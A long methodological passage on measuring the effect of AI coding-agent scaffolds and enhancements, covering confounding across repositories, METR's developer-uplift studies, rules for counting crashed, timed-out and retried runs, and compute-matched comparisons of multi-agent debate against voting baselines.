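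In 285 of those repositories, only one of the five agents had worked. The agent's effect on speed can't be separated from the repository's there, and more pull requests of the same kind would not help. In the other 107, agents can be compared within the same project. Even then, pull requests from one repository tend to resemble one another, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate its precision.

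Pooling can also hide a difference. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agent-supported and human pull requests changed a project's tests, using 18,375 agent-supported and 95,759 human pull requests from 391 Java repositories. With all repositories pooled, the rates were almost equal, at 60.1% for agent-supported work and 59.4% for human work. Within a typical repository, and for changes of the same size, they were 55.0% and 45.8%, a difference of about 9 points (95% interval 6.9 to 11.5).

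The two results disagree mainly because agent-supported work came disproportionately from repositories where people change tests less often. Agent-supported work had the higher rate of test changes in 272 repositories and the lower rate in 114. The direction reversed on another measure, the share of changed lines that were tests in pull requests that changed both tests and other code. This share was slightly higher for human work when the researchers pooled all the pull requests, but 5.8 percentage points higher for agent-supported work within repositories.

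The within-repository figure is the better guide, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent. The model adjusts for the repository and the size of the change, but not for the kind of task or its date. Agent-supported work became common only from mid-2025, and developers may have chosen agents for tasks that needed new tests anyway. Some of the "human" pull requests may also have involved an agent that left no trace.

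### Baselines from an earlier date

If a team saves money by running only the enhanced configuration and takes the base score from an old publication, the difference between the scores may partly reflect other changes since publication. The benchmark's maintainers may have repaired or removed tasks, software packages may have changed, and the vendor may have updated the model behind the same name. Suppose the published base score is 52% and the enhanced configuration now gets 61%. The team reruns the base configuration and gets 59%. If noise is negligible, 7 of the 9 points came from other changes, and the team can conclude this without identifying them. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model version, the team can run both configurations on a current version.

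In Pinna and colleagues' data, a gap between the acceptance rates of Devin and Copilot disappeared when both were measured over the same dates. Devin's rate was 61.6% over 32 weeks from December 2024, and Copilot's was 68.0% over 11 weeks from May 2025. In the 11 weeks with data for all five agents, both had a rate of 68.0%. Devin's rate had risen during the longer period, so its early months lowered its average. Pinna and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, its users or its tasks had changed.

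The date on which researchers collect outcomes also matters. Russo had agents' results up to 30 July 2025 but collected the human results in June 2026, which gave human pull requests up to eleven more months to reach a decision. When Russo applied the July cutoff to both, 8.1% of the resolved human pull requests counted as open again. The main result, the ratio of how much waiting times vary across repositories for agents to how much they vary for humans, rose from 1.39 to 1.76.

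Sometimes nobody can rerun the baseline. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, but only by assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents write longer code for the same job, part of the eightfold increase does not reflect more work done. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion.

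### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's studies of software developers show how selection can distort even a randomised comparison. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took longer with AI. METR began a second study in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider its results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

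| Cohort | Hourly pay | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers are only those who agreed to take part again, at a third of the pay, and both of the later intervals include zero, so the first two rows do not establish a change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up. The new developers also came from a more diverse set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, so the difference between −18% and −4% need not reflect experience with the tools.

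According to METR (2026), more developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, so the study lost people who expected AI to help them the most. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

Both kinds of selection probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 40% on the other half. The average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the larger saving, the average over the remaining tasks is 20%. The random draw still gives a fair estimate for the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

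METR therefore regards its estimate as a likely lower bound. It believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report their hours. Some developers did not finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, which is a separate problem because it arises after assignment.

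In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first study recalls that they also withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. So the slowdown measured in that study may also be too pessimistic about AI's effect on developers' work as a whole, though nobody knows by how much.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to gauge how much the missing cases matter. The speed-up in the later data was 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. Assuming that half of the cases were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, TFD calculated a speed-up of roughly 20%. This figure is a scenario rather than an estimate, because TFD chose values that lean towards a large speed-up. TFD also stresses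 that no such calculation can correct for unobserved cases.

A company that tests an enhanced configuration on its own staff could have the same problem. Staff who rely on the enhancement have a reason to leave the tasks it suits best out of the test, because random assignment might give them the base configuration for those tasks.

### Identical tasks and random assignment

When software does all the work, the simplest remedy is to have both configurations attempt every task from a fresh copy of the starting files. The tester then makes a paired comparison, comparing the results task by task. If the company in the first example ran both configurations on all 200 of its tasks, each would solve about 110, and the 30-point gap would disappear without anyone having to label tasks as hard or easy.

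The result still applies only to that kind of task. People often take on different work once they have a better tool, as some of METR's developers reported. METR's May 2026 note *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, and shows that the three can differ substantially. A comparison on a fixed set of old tasks can miss a benefit that comes mostly from doing new ones.

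People can't attempt the same task twice as if for the first time, so a study with human users needs different people for each configuration. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not withhold a task or choose their model. The pilot compares two models rather than two configurations of one, and a single task is weak evidence about other work, but the design would work equally well for testing a scaffold.

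Random assignment is better than any list of controls in one respect: it balances the two sides on everything that precedes the draw, including things nobody has thought of. But it does so only on average. If a tester randomly splits 200 tasks, half of them hard, into two sets of 100, the shares of hard tasks will typically differ by about 7 percentage points. If the pass rate is 30% on hard tasks and 80% on easy ones, that difference alone moves the scores apart by about 3.5 points. The tester can prevent this by randomly halving the hard tasks and the easy tasks separately.

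A study can randomly assign either tasks or whole users to a configuration. Assigning tasks lets each user work with both configurations, so differences in skill cancel out, but users may withhold tasks or carry over habits from one configuration to the other. Assigning whole users removes most of the reason to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects it to worsen selection bias among developers, since some would have to work without AI entirely, and to make effects harder to detect. Its second study would have randomized 57 developers instead of more than 800 tasks.

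When randomisation isn't possible, researchers can compare the same users or firms before and after they adopt a tool. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, did this with 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among firms that have not yet adopted from the change among those that have. If adopters go from 100 code changes a week to 130 while the others go from 100 to 120, the estimated effect is 10, not 30. Chen and Stratton found that coding productivity rose, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output, partly because code review became a bottleneck. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which may not hold if, for example, a firm hires better engineers in the month it buys the tool.

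### Differences that nobody recorded

Stratification and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences recorded in the data. The hard tasks in the earlier example might include two kinds that the records do not distinguish, with both configurations solving 50% of one kind and 10% of the other. If the more difficult kind makes up three-quarters of the base configuration's hard tasks but only a quarter of the enhanced configuration's, the base configuration solves 20% of its hard tasks and the enhanced configuration solves 40%. A comparison within hard tasks would then show a 20-point gain even though the enhancement has no effect.

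The attributes in real records can leave much of the variation in an outcome unexplained. Those that Russo first included, such as the agent, the type of change and the repository's popularity and language, accounted for 41% of the between-repository variance in waiting time. Adding the repository's size and age explained less than 1% of the remaining 59%. Stated policies on AI and the role of the person who launched the agent also explained little, although both had seemed plausible explanations.

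Adding more variables can even mislead. Russo adjusted for the number of changes that others made to the project while a pull request was open, and this appeared to explain 20% of the variance between repositories. But a pull request that stays open longer sees more changes, so the count partly measured the outcome. When Russo counted changes over a fixed seven days instead, all the added variables together explained 1.5%. A tester who sorts tasks into easy and hard by how many steps the agent took risks the same mistake. The enhancement may change the number of steps, so difficulty labels should be based on information from before the run.

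A tester can calculate how large unrecorded differences would have to be to explain a gain. By the earlier arithmetic, a remaining 5-point gain would vanish if some unrecorded feature lowered the pass rate by 25 points and were 20 points more common among the base configuration's tasks. In Pinna and colleagues' data, acceptance rates differed by 29 points between the task types with the highest and lowest rates, so a feature that strong is quite possible, and a 5-point gain from unmatched records is weak evidence.

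## Counting runs that fail, stop early or are retried

Even when both configurations attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, some attempts end without an ordinary pass or fail. The scaffold may crash, the model's provider may stop responding, or the agent may run out of time. The tester has to decide whether to count these attempts in the denominator of the pass rate. If one configuration has more of them, that decision can create a false gain or hide a real one.

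Suppose the base configuration solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes on 2, while the enhanced one solves 56 and crashes on 20. If crashes count as failures, the enhanced configuration scores 56% and the base 60%. If crashes are excluded, the enhanced configuration scores 70% (56 of 80) and the base 61% (60 of 98). Which comparison is right depends on why the runs crashed. If the new scaffold runs out of memory on large projects, its users will see the same crashes, and excluding them overstates its performance. If a provider outage hit 20 tasks at random during the enhanced run, the crashes have nothing to do with the enhancement, and counting them as failures hides a real gain.

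### Infrastructure faults and the configuration's own failures

Several benchmarks from 2026 use similar rules to decide which failed attempts to count and which to repeat. *InfraBench* (2026), in which agents repair and maintain computer systems, repeats any attempt that breaks down before the agent starts work. It counts all later failures, including timeouts and damage the agent does to its environment, so an agent can't get another attempt by causing a failure. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, counts running out of memory or time as the agent's failure but replaces attempts interrupted by an API failure or a cancelled job. Such interruptions can be very common. The benchmark discarded 345 interrupted attempts while collecting 768 scored ones.

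The rules below are a reasonable default.

| What ended the attempt | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The environment failed to start | Repeat the attempt, with no score for the first |
| A provider outage, exhausted account credit or a cancelled job | Repeat the attempt, with no score for the first |
| The grader broke down | Grade the saved work again |
| The agent reached a limit on time, steps, memory or tokens | Grade whatever the agent left |
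| The agent damaged its environment, or its scaffold crashed | Grade whatever is left, and count a failure if grading is impossible |
| The model refused, or a content filter blocked its reply | Count a failure, with its own label |
| An infrastructure fault persisted after a set number of repeats | Count a failure, and also report the range of possible scores |

Practice varies most on the last row. Liu and Han remove such attempts from the denominator, while *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, counts them as unsuccessful when it compares scaffolds. The tester can avoid choosing by reporting the range, which comes from counting every missing attempt first as a failure and then as a pass. If all 22 crashes in the example were infrastructure faults that nobody could repeat, the enhanced configuration's score would lie between 56% and 76% and the base's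 between 60% and 62%. The enhanced configuration could then be anywhere from 6 points worse than the base to 16 points better, before allowing for noise.

The range of possible scores is narrow only if few attempts are missing. *From Evidence to Action* calls the share of planned attempts that received a score "evaluation coverage", and reports 2,062 of 2,073 for one group of experiments. Infrastructure errors forced *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, to exclude about 27% of attempts from an analysis of how agents fail. If 27% of a configuration's attempts are missing, its possible scores span 27 percentage points.

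Dropping attempts that end in infrastructure faults can bias a comparison, even when the agent did not cause the faults. Suppose one model call in 500 hits a provider error that ends the attempt. A base configuration that makes 10 calls per task loses about 2% of its attempts, and an enhanced one that makes 100 calls loses about 18%. Within each configuration, attempts at the tasks that need the most calls are the most likely to be lost, and those tasks tend to be hard. The remaining attempts therefore make the enhanced configuration look better than it is. Repeating the lost attempts until they finish removes this bias. If that isn't possible, *ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for embodied tasks, recommends discarding both attempts of a pair when a fault may have affected either one. Both configurations are then compared on the same tasks, though perhaps not on a representative set.

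*ETA* also requires testers to fix the exclusion rules and the denominator before they see any results. Replacement attempts need the same caution. *Accelerate Bench* selects the three attempts to count by when they finished and whether they were valid, never by their scores.

A comparison has to count errors that the scaffold causes, because preventing them may be most of what an enhancement does. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes scaffolds that agents rewrote over several rounds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of the gain came from attempts that had ended in an error or a timeout under the original scaffold, so a tester who dropped those attempts would have found almost no gain. For GPT-5.6 Luna, timeouts on unfamiliar benchmarks rose from 6% to 31%. This was the main reason its score fell, and dropping timeouts would have hidden much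 of that loss.

### The GAIA study and its three ways of counting

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, shows how much the treatment of faulty attempts can matter. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps, and its official scorer grades the final answer. Starace preregistered a comparison of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the same kind of loop as in Gringras's study.
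- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one copy of the model plans, a second carries out the plan with tools, and a third decides whether the answer is good enough or needs more work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation.

Five models ran in each configuration: Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and GPT-5.5. They had three attempts at each of 139 questions, 53 from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Starace had planned to use extended reasoning but turned it off for all runs to control the cost.

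Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without an error. The other 348 were all attempts by the Claude models. A few failed because of over-long conversations, content filters or large PDF files, but 314 ended when a model tried to open certain web pages and Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own software library could not read. Starace patched the library before the third round of attempts, but the same error code kept ending attempts. The fault affected only the two scaffolds with planners, and not ReAct, which used a different web tool.

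Starace reported the results in three ways. The first counts every error as a wrong answer. The second drops the 314 attempts with the web fault. The third keeps only questions that every model and scaffold finished at least once. For Opus, the pass rates were:

| Level and way of counting | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, errors count as wrong | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14.0 points |
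| Level 2, web faults dropped | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 points |
| Level 2, shared questions only | 58.3% | 72.1% | 67.9% | 13.7 points |
| Level 1, errors count as wrong | 83.0% | 76.1% | 70.4% | 12.6 points |
| Level 1, web faults dropped | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 2.9 points |
| Level 1, shared questions only | 82.7% | 76.3% | 71.2% | 11.5 points |

At Level 2, where the planning scaffolds were ahead, counting the faults as wrong answers shrank their lead. At Level 1, it made them look worse than ReAct, although the three were about equal on the attempts without faults. The third method barely differs from the first because it only removes some questions and still counts faulty attempts at the rest as wrong.

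Starace treats the second method as the corrected reading. That would be right if the faults had occurred at random, but they may not have. Starace links them to long conversations that the testing software had shortened, removing web addresses the model later needed. Harder questions probably produce longer conversations, so the dropped attempts may have had a lower chance of success than the rest. If Opus would have answered only 40% of them correctly under Planner-Actor-Rater, the Level 2 lead of Planner-Actor-Rater over ReAct would be about 21 points.

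Starace's counts show that Planner-Actor-Rater leads ReAct at Level 2 whether its missing attempts would have passed or failed. The lead is 14 points if they would all have failed and 32 if they would all have passed. At Level 1, ReAct could be anywhere from 13 points ahead of planner-then-executor to 3 points behind, so even the direction of the gap is unknown. Starace's 95% intervals for the Level 2 gap are 7 to 22 points by the first method and 21 to 36 by the second. They barely overlap because neither includes the uncertainty about which method to use.

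Repeating the 314 attempts after a full repair would have resolved most of this uncertainty. Starace did repeat 1,446 requests that Anthropic's service had rejected because the account had run out of credit. The first round can also be used as a check, because Opus had no web faults in it. Comparing only first attempts would avoid the problem but add noise.

The counting method affects whether one of the study's preregistered predictions holds. Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. At Level 1, with web faults dropped, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, which fits the prediction. With errors counted as wrong, the gaps were 23, 7 and 13, which do not fit it. At Level 2, the prediction failed under every method. The method also affects the cost per correct answer, because some faulty attempts used tokens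 before they ended. Each correct Level 2 answer from Sonnet under Planner-Actor-Rater cost $1.20 with those attempts included and $0.97 without them.

### What the 28 points measure

The scaffolds in the study did not all have the same tools, a flaw that no treatment of missing attempts can correct. The preregistration called for one set of tools, but ReAct kept the default set of the software it came from. All three scaffolds had a command line and Python, but ReAct also had a web browser that it operated page by page, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the control loop and the tools together.

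The headline result, a 28-point gain for Opus at Level 2, is therefore an estimate of what Opus gained from a whole package, under the more favourable way of counting. Search may have contributed more than planning did, and running ReAct again with the other scaffolds' tools would separate the two. The same doubt applies to Starace's finding that Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct at Level 2 for Claude models but not detectably for Gemini or GPT-5.5. It also applies to the finding that ReAct made about three times as many tool calls as planner-then-executor, since a browser may need more calls than a search tool to get the same information.

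Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools. For Opus at Level 2, they differed by 4.3 points when errors were counted as wrong and by 1.3 points when web faults were dropped. The intervals for both differences include zero, so there is no good evidence that the arrangement of planning and acting mattered for Opus.

The choice of scaffold did matter for some other models. Haiku scored 45.9% at Level 1 under Planner-Actor-Rater and 22.6% under planner-then-executor, with few attempts missing. This supports Starace's prediction that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1, and it does not depend on the ReAct results. Gemini showed the opposite pattern at Level 2, scoring 75.2% under Planner-Actor-Rater and 86.0% under planner-then-executor, with no attempts missing. Starace also predicted that planner-then-executor would do especially well on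 questions with attached documents. The results did not support this once Starace excluded the web faults, although only 16 questions had such documents.

### Attempts that a limit cut short

When an agent reaches a limit, the tester can count the attempt as a failure, drop it, or grade the work as it stands. Liu and Han grade it because they consider reaching limits part of what a scaffold delivers. The largest deficit they report for a scaffold involves such a limit. With Qwen3.8-27B on about 445 coding tasks, OpenCode scored 7.9 points below Claude Code and 9.2 below mini-SWE-agent.

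OpenCode capped each reply at 32,000 tokens, and the model sometimes reached the cap in the middle of its reasoning. OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, so 34 attempts ended at the cap. Of these, 33 failed and 32 left the project's code unchanged. Replies reached Claude Code's cap in 52 attempts, but Claude Code nearly always prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended there.

When Liu and Han instead leave out the tasks on which either side reached a limit or lost its attempt, OpenCode's deficits shrink to 3.4 and 4.6 points. Those figures omit about half of the disadvantage an OpenCode user would have had with this model. To check the cause, Liu and Han reran 73 affected tasks, alternating between the usual cap and one four times as high. OpenCode passed 86 of 146 attempts under the usual cap and 99 of 146 under the higher one. This is consistent with the cap causing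 OpenCode to fail some tasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

Time limits raise a different problem, because an agent may have finished the job without having stopped. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, cancelled coding agents after 20 minutes and then graded whatever changes they had made. Of 81 cancelled attempts, 22 had already produced a patch that passed the tests. (In *Benchmarks as Software*, the share was lower: 11.8% of graded timeouts passed.)

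In Arjmandi's study, the rule for counting timed-out attempts determines which scaffold scores higher. Opus 4.8 made 160 planned attempts in Anthropic's own agent software and 160 in deepagents, a scaffold that works with many vendors' models. When the grader scored the work as it stood, deepagents had 80 passes and Anthropic's software had 78. But deepagents reached the time limit 32 times and Anthropic's software once, and 11 of deepagents' passes came from these cancelled attempts. If those 11 count as failures, deepagents falls to 69 passes and trails by 5.6 percentage points. In documents deposited before the study, Arjmandi had planned to count timeouts as failures, but the grader scored the patches anyway. The revised paper discloses the change.

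Both rules are reasonable, depending on how the agent will be used. Someone who collects the work after 20 minutes and tests it can use those 11 patches, but someone who needs the agent to finish unattended can't count on them, because nothing marks a cancelled attempt as complete. It seems best to report both figures whenever one configuration times out more often.

Stopping a whole study early can have a similar effect. Arjmandi's spending limit halted the work after 454 graded attempts, when the pass rates of the four main configurations were about 5 points higher than their final ones. A likely reason is that slow attempts were still unfinished, though Arjmandi notes that two snapshots can't prove it.

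### Retrying only the failures

To save money, a team may run its base configuration once and try the enhanced one only on the tasks the base configuration failed. This can produce a large apparent gain even if the enhancement has no effect.

If a base configuration has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, it will fail about 50 of them. A team then runs an "enhanced" configuration, which is in fact identical to the base, on those 50 failed tasks, and it solves about 25. When these are added to the original successes, the success rate appears to rise from 50% to 75%.

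The cause is regression to the mean. An agent fails a task partly because the task is hard and partly through bad luck. Picking out the failures picks out the bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next attempt, so results on those tasks improve on average even if nothing has changed. In the notation used earlier, where p₀(x) is the base configuration's chance of passing task x, the false gain is

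average over tasks x of p₀(x) [ 1 − p₀(x) ]

The false gain from retrying each failed task once is largest, at 25 points, when the configuration has a 50% chance of solving every task. If it solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the score before retries is still 50%, but the false gain is only 9 points. If it always solves half and never solves the rest, there is no false gain.

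A fair comparison also gives the base configuration a second attempt at the same 50 failures. It solves about 25 of them, so both totals come to about 75% and the gain disappears. Alternatively, both configurations can attempt all 100 tasks once. Each then solves about 25 tasks that the other fails, but a team that reruns only the base configuration's failures sees only the tasks that the enhanced one gains. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, found that rerunning could turn successes into failures as well as failures into successes.

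Liu and Han ran this control on a real enhancement. They took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, either after a reply hit the cap or without changing the code, and added an instruction to continue, copied from Claude Code. On two new attempts per task, the modified version passed 63.4% of the time and the unmodified version 58.5%, a difference that was not significant. Without the control, the instruction could have been credited with the full 63.4%. It took effect in only 15% of the new attempts, because most of them did not run into the original problem again.

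Methods that let an agent learn from its mistakes are especially prone to this error because they can only start from a failure. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) examined 181 failed attempts at fixing bugs in Python programs. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of them. The rate was 9.4 percentage points higher when the agent also received a record of its failed attempt, but the difference was not significant. A study without the plain retry could have attributed the full 39% to the memory. First attempts had passed 60% of the time, about twice the plain retry's rate, which suggests that many of the failures came from harder tasks.

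Two other studies with the same control reached similar results. *Repair or Resample?* gave 536 failed attempts up to three more tries each, and neither self-criticism nor a separate critic did better than an unguided rerun. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tested three ways of learning from failure on computer-control tasks. With the same number of trials, none beat plain retries in every setting, but some did in particular settings, so a gain can remain under this control.

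Retrying after a failure also requires knowing that the first attempt failed. In a benchmark, hidden tests show this, but users often have nothing comparable, so even a real gain from retries may be unavailable to them. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering, therefore retries only infrastructure faults. It records how many attempts each result took and why earlier ones failed, and reports scores with and without the retries.

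## Matching the amount of compute

The retry control, which gives the base configuration its own second attempt, is a simple case of compute matching. Intensified configurations use more compute by design, so comparisons with them always need some form of matching. The tester has to decide which kind of compute to count and how the base configuration should use its allotment.

### Four ways to use more compute

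The common methods are:

- Self-consistency: the model answers the same question several times independently, and a script picks the most frequent answer.
- Longer reasoning: the model writes more intermediate text before it answers, usually because the user chose a higher effort setting or token limit.
- Debate: several copies of the model answer, read one another's answers and then answer again, for a set number of rounds.
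- Parallel agents: several copies work at the same time, on the whole task or on parts of it, and another copy combines their results.

Self-consistency needs no communication between the copies. It works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five samples is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%.

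Because voting is so simple, one base attempt is a weak reference for the other three methods. A debate among five agents starts with five independent answers, and a vote over those answers will often beat a single attempt. The debate can therefore beat a single attempt even if the discussion made the answers worse. Longer reasoning or parallel agents may likewise beat one short attempt because of the additional tokens, which the base configuration could have used in some other way.

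### The PACE framework

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a procedure for such comparisons, whose name stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. The tester logs six resources for each side:

- reasoning tokens
- total tokens, both read and written
- money
- time
- the number of independent samples
- calls to external tools and checkers, such as a search engine or a test suite

Two systems are rarely equal on all six resources. For example, five samples drawn in parallel cost about five times as much as one but take about as long. Before seeing any results, the tester therefore declares which resources the comparison will match. The baseline may draw several samples, reason for longer or do both, but each sample must be generated without access to the others' output. Any remaining advantage of the multi-agent system then has to come from communication.

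Exact equality isn't necessary, because the conclusion depends on which side used more:

| Declared resources used by the baseline | Multi-agent system scores higher | Multi-agent system does not score higher |
|---|---|---|
| No more than the multi-agent system | Undetermined | Rules out a gain from communication |
| At least as much as the multi-agent system | Supports a gain over this baseline | Undetermined |

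Both rules assume that the difference is larger than the noise. The lower left cell also supports only a limited claim, since another baseline with the same budget might have done better.

PACE splits the raw difference between a multi-agent system A and a single attempt G into two parts:

p(A) − p(G) = [ p(A) − f(B) ] + [ f(B) − p(G) ]

Here p is accuracy, B is A's compute budget, and f(B) is the best accuracy that any setup without communication could reach on that budget. The first bracket is the coordination effect and the second is the compute effect. Nobody knows f(B) exactly, so the tester uses the accuracy of the best baseline measured. Apart from noise, this can't exceed f(B), so the estimate may overstate the coordination effect but won't understate it.

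Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's example uses results by Choi and colleagues, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Accuracy was 0.670 for a single run, 0.747 for a vote over five samples, and 0.715 for a two-round debate among five agents. Voting alone added 0.076 to the single run's accuracy, and the debate scored 0.031 below the vote (both differences come from the unrounded scores). Comparing the debate only with the single run would make its 0.045 gain look like a benefit of discussion. The vote used the debate's first-round answers, so it must have used less compute than the whole debate. The result therefore falls in the upper right cell of the table.

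If the debate had scored 0.760, the same baseline would have settled nothing, because the debate used more tokens. The tester would have needed a larger vote, and the required size follows from counting tokens. Let a prompt have c tokens and an answer ℓ tokens, so that one sample costs c + ℓ. In a debate with K agents and T rounds:

1. Every agent reads the prompt and writes an answer in every round, which costs KT(c + ℓ).
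2. In every round after the first, each agent also reads the latest answers of the K − 1 others, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ.
3. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the token-matched number of samples:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

For five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = 0.5), k = 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. A five-sample vote uses a quarter of the debate's tokens, and a ten-sample vote, with one sample for each call in the debate, uses half. With a third round, k rises to 35. The formula counts tokens read and tokens written equally. Vendors usually charge less for tokens read, so matching on price would give a vote with fewer samples.

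### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the framework to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies reported both a single attempt and a multi-sample baseline, which allowed 318 paired contrasts. The multi-agent system beat the single attempt in 123 of them, but 53 of these leads disappeared against the multi-sample baseline. Most of the 53 were small enough to have been noise.

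The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines. Under the directional rule, 356 configurations were not ahead of a suitable baseline, 51 were ahead and 109 were undetermined.

The 4.2-point deficit can't be taken as the usual effect of using several agents. The collection is not a systematic sample, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. Only two studies enforced a shared budget. The systems also averaged 3.2 points below a single attempt, so the collection contains many that would have looked poor against any baseline. The more useful finding is how often an apparent win depended on the choice of baseline.

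Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A three-round debate among five copies of the model got 56.7% right and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a 16-sample vote got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points behind the vote to 3.5 points ahead, so debate could still have a modest benefit. Mixture-of-agents, in which one call combines the answers of several others, scored 7.2 points below the vote at equal tokens, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

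A second task divided the evidence so that no agent saw all of it. Debate scored 18.2%, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 agents that had the same partial views and used almost as many tokens. This advantage is real but has little practical value, because guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, a debate with irrelevant messages scored 24.8%, and a single call given all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens. The experiment used one small model for its main tests, and the second task was artificial, so neither result is strong evidence about today's strongest models.

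### Studies with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agent could spend the whole budget in one call, while each multi-agent design had to divide it among its agents. They tested four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on two sets of questions that require chaining several facts. The table shows accuracy averaged over models and question sets for the single agent and two of the designs. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next.

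| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams led only when the cap was 100 tokens, which was too few for either side to reason usefully. The cap didn't count prompts and answers, and a team has more of both, which may explain that lead. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

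Tran and Kiela matched the caps on reasoning tokens but not the number of tokens used. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000, the sequential team wrote about twice as many reasoning tokens as the single agent. The single agent still answered 124 questions that the team missed, while the team answered 72 that the single agent missed. The mismatch strengthens the case against the sequential team, because the single agent did better with fewer tokens, but it weakens the few results in favour of teams. On the harder question set with a cap of 5,000, debate led the single agent by 5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of that lead disappeared when a prompt encouraged the single agent to think for longer.

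They also give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. An agent writes a message to another agent from the context it saw, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore never do worse than a reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and the argument doesn't cover how well they use a long or confusing context.

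Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, measured cost rather than holding it constant. They compared a five-sample vote with six methods that automatically design multi-agent systems, using mathematics, science, coding and web-research benchmarks. The vote usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost, and by PACE's rule such results rule out a gain from communication. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, on which some of the systems clearly beat the vote when built from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also cost more there, so the result is undetermined without knowing what a vote with the same budget would have scored.

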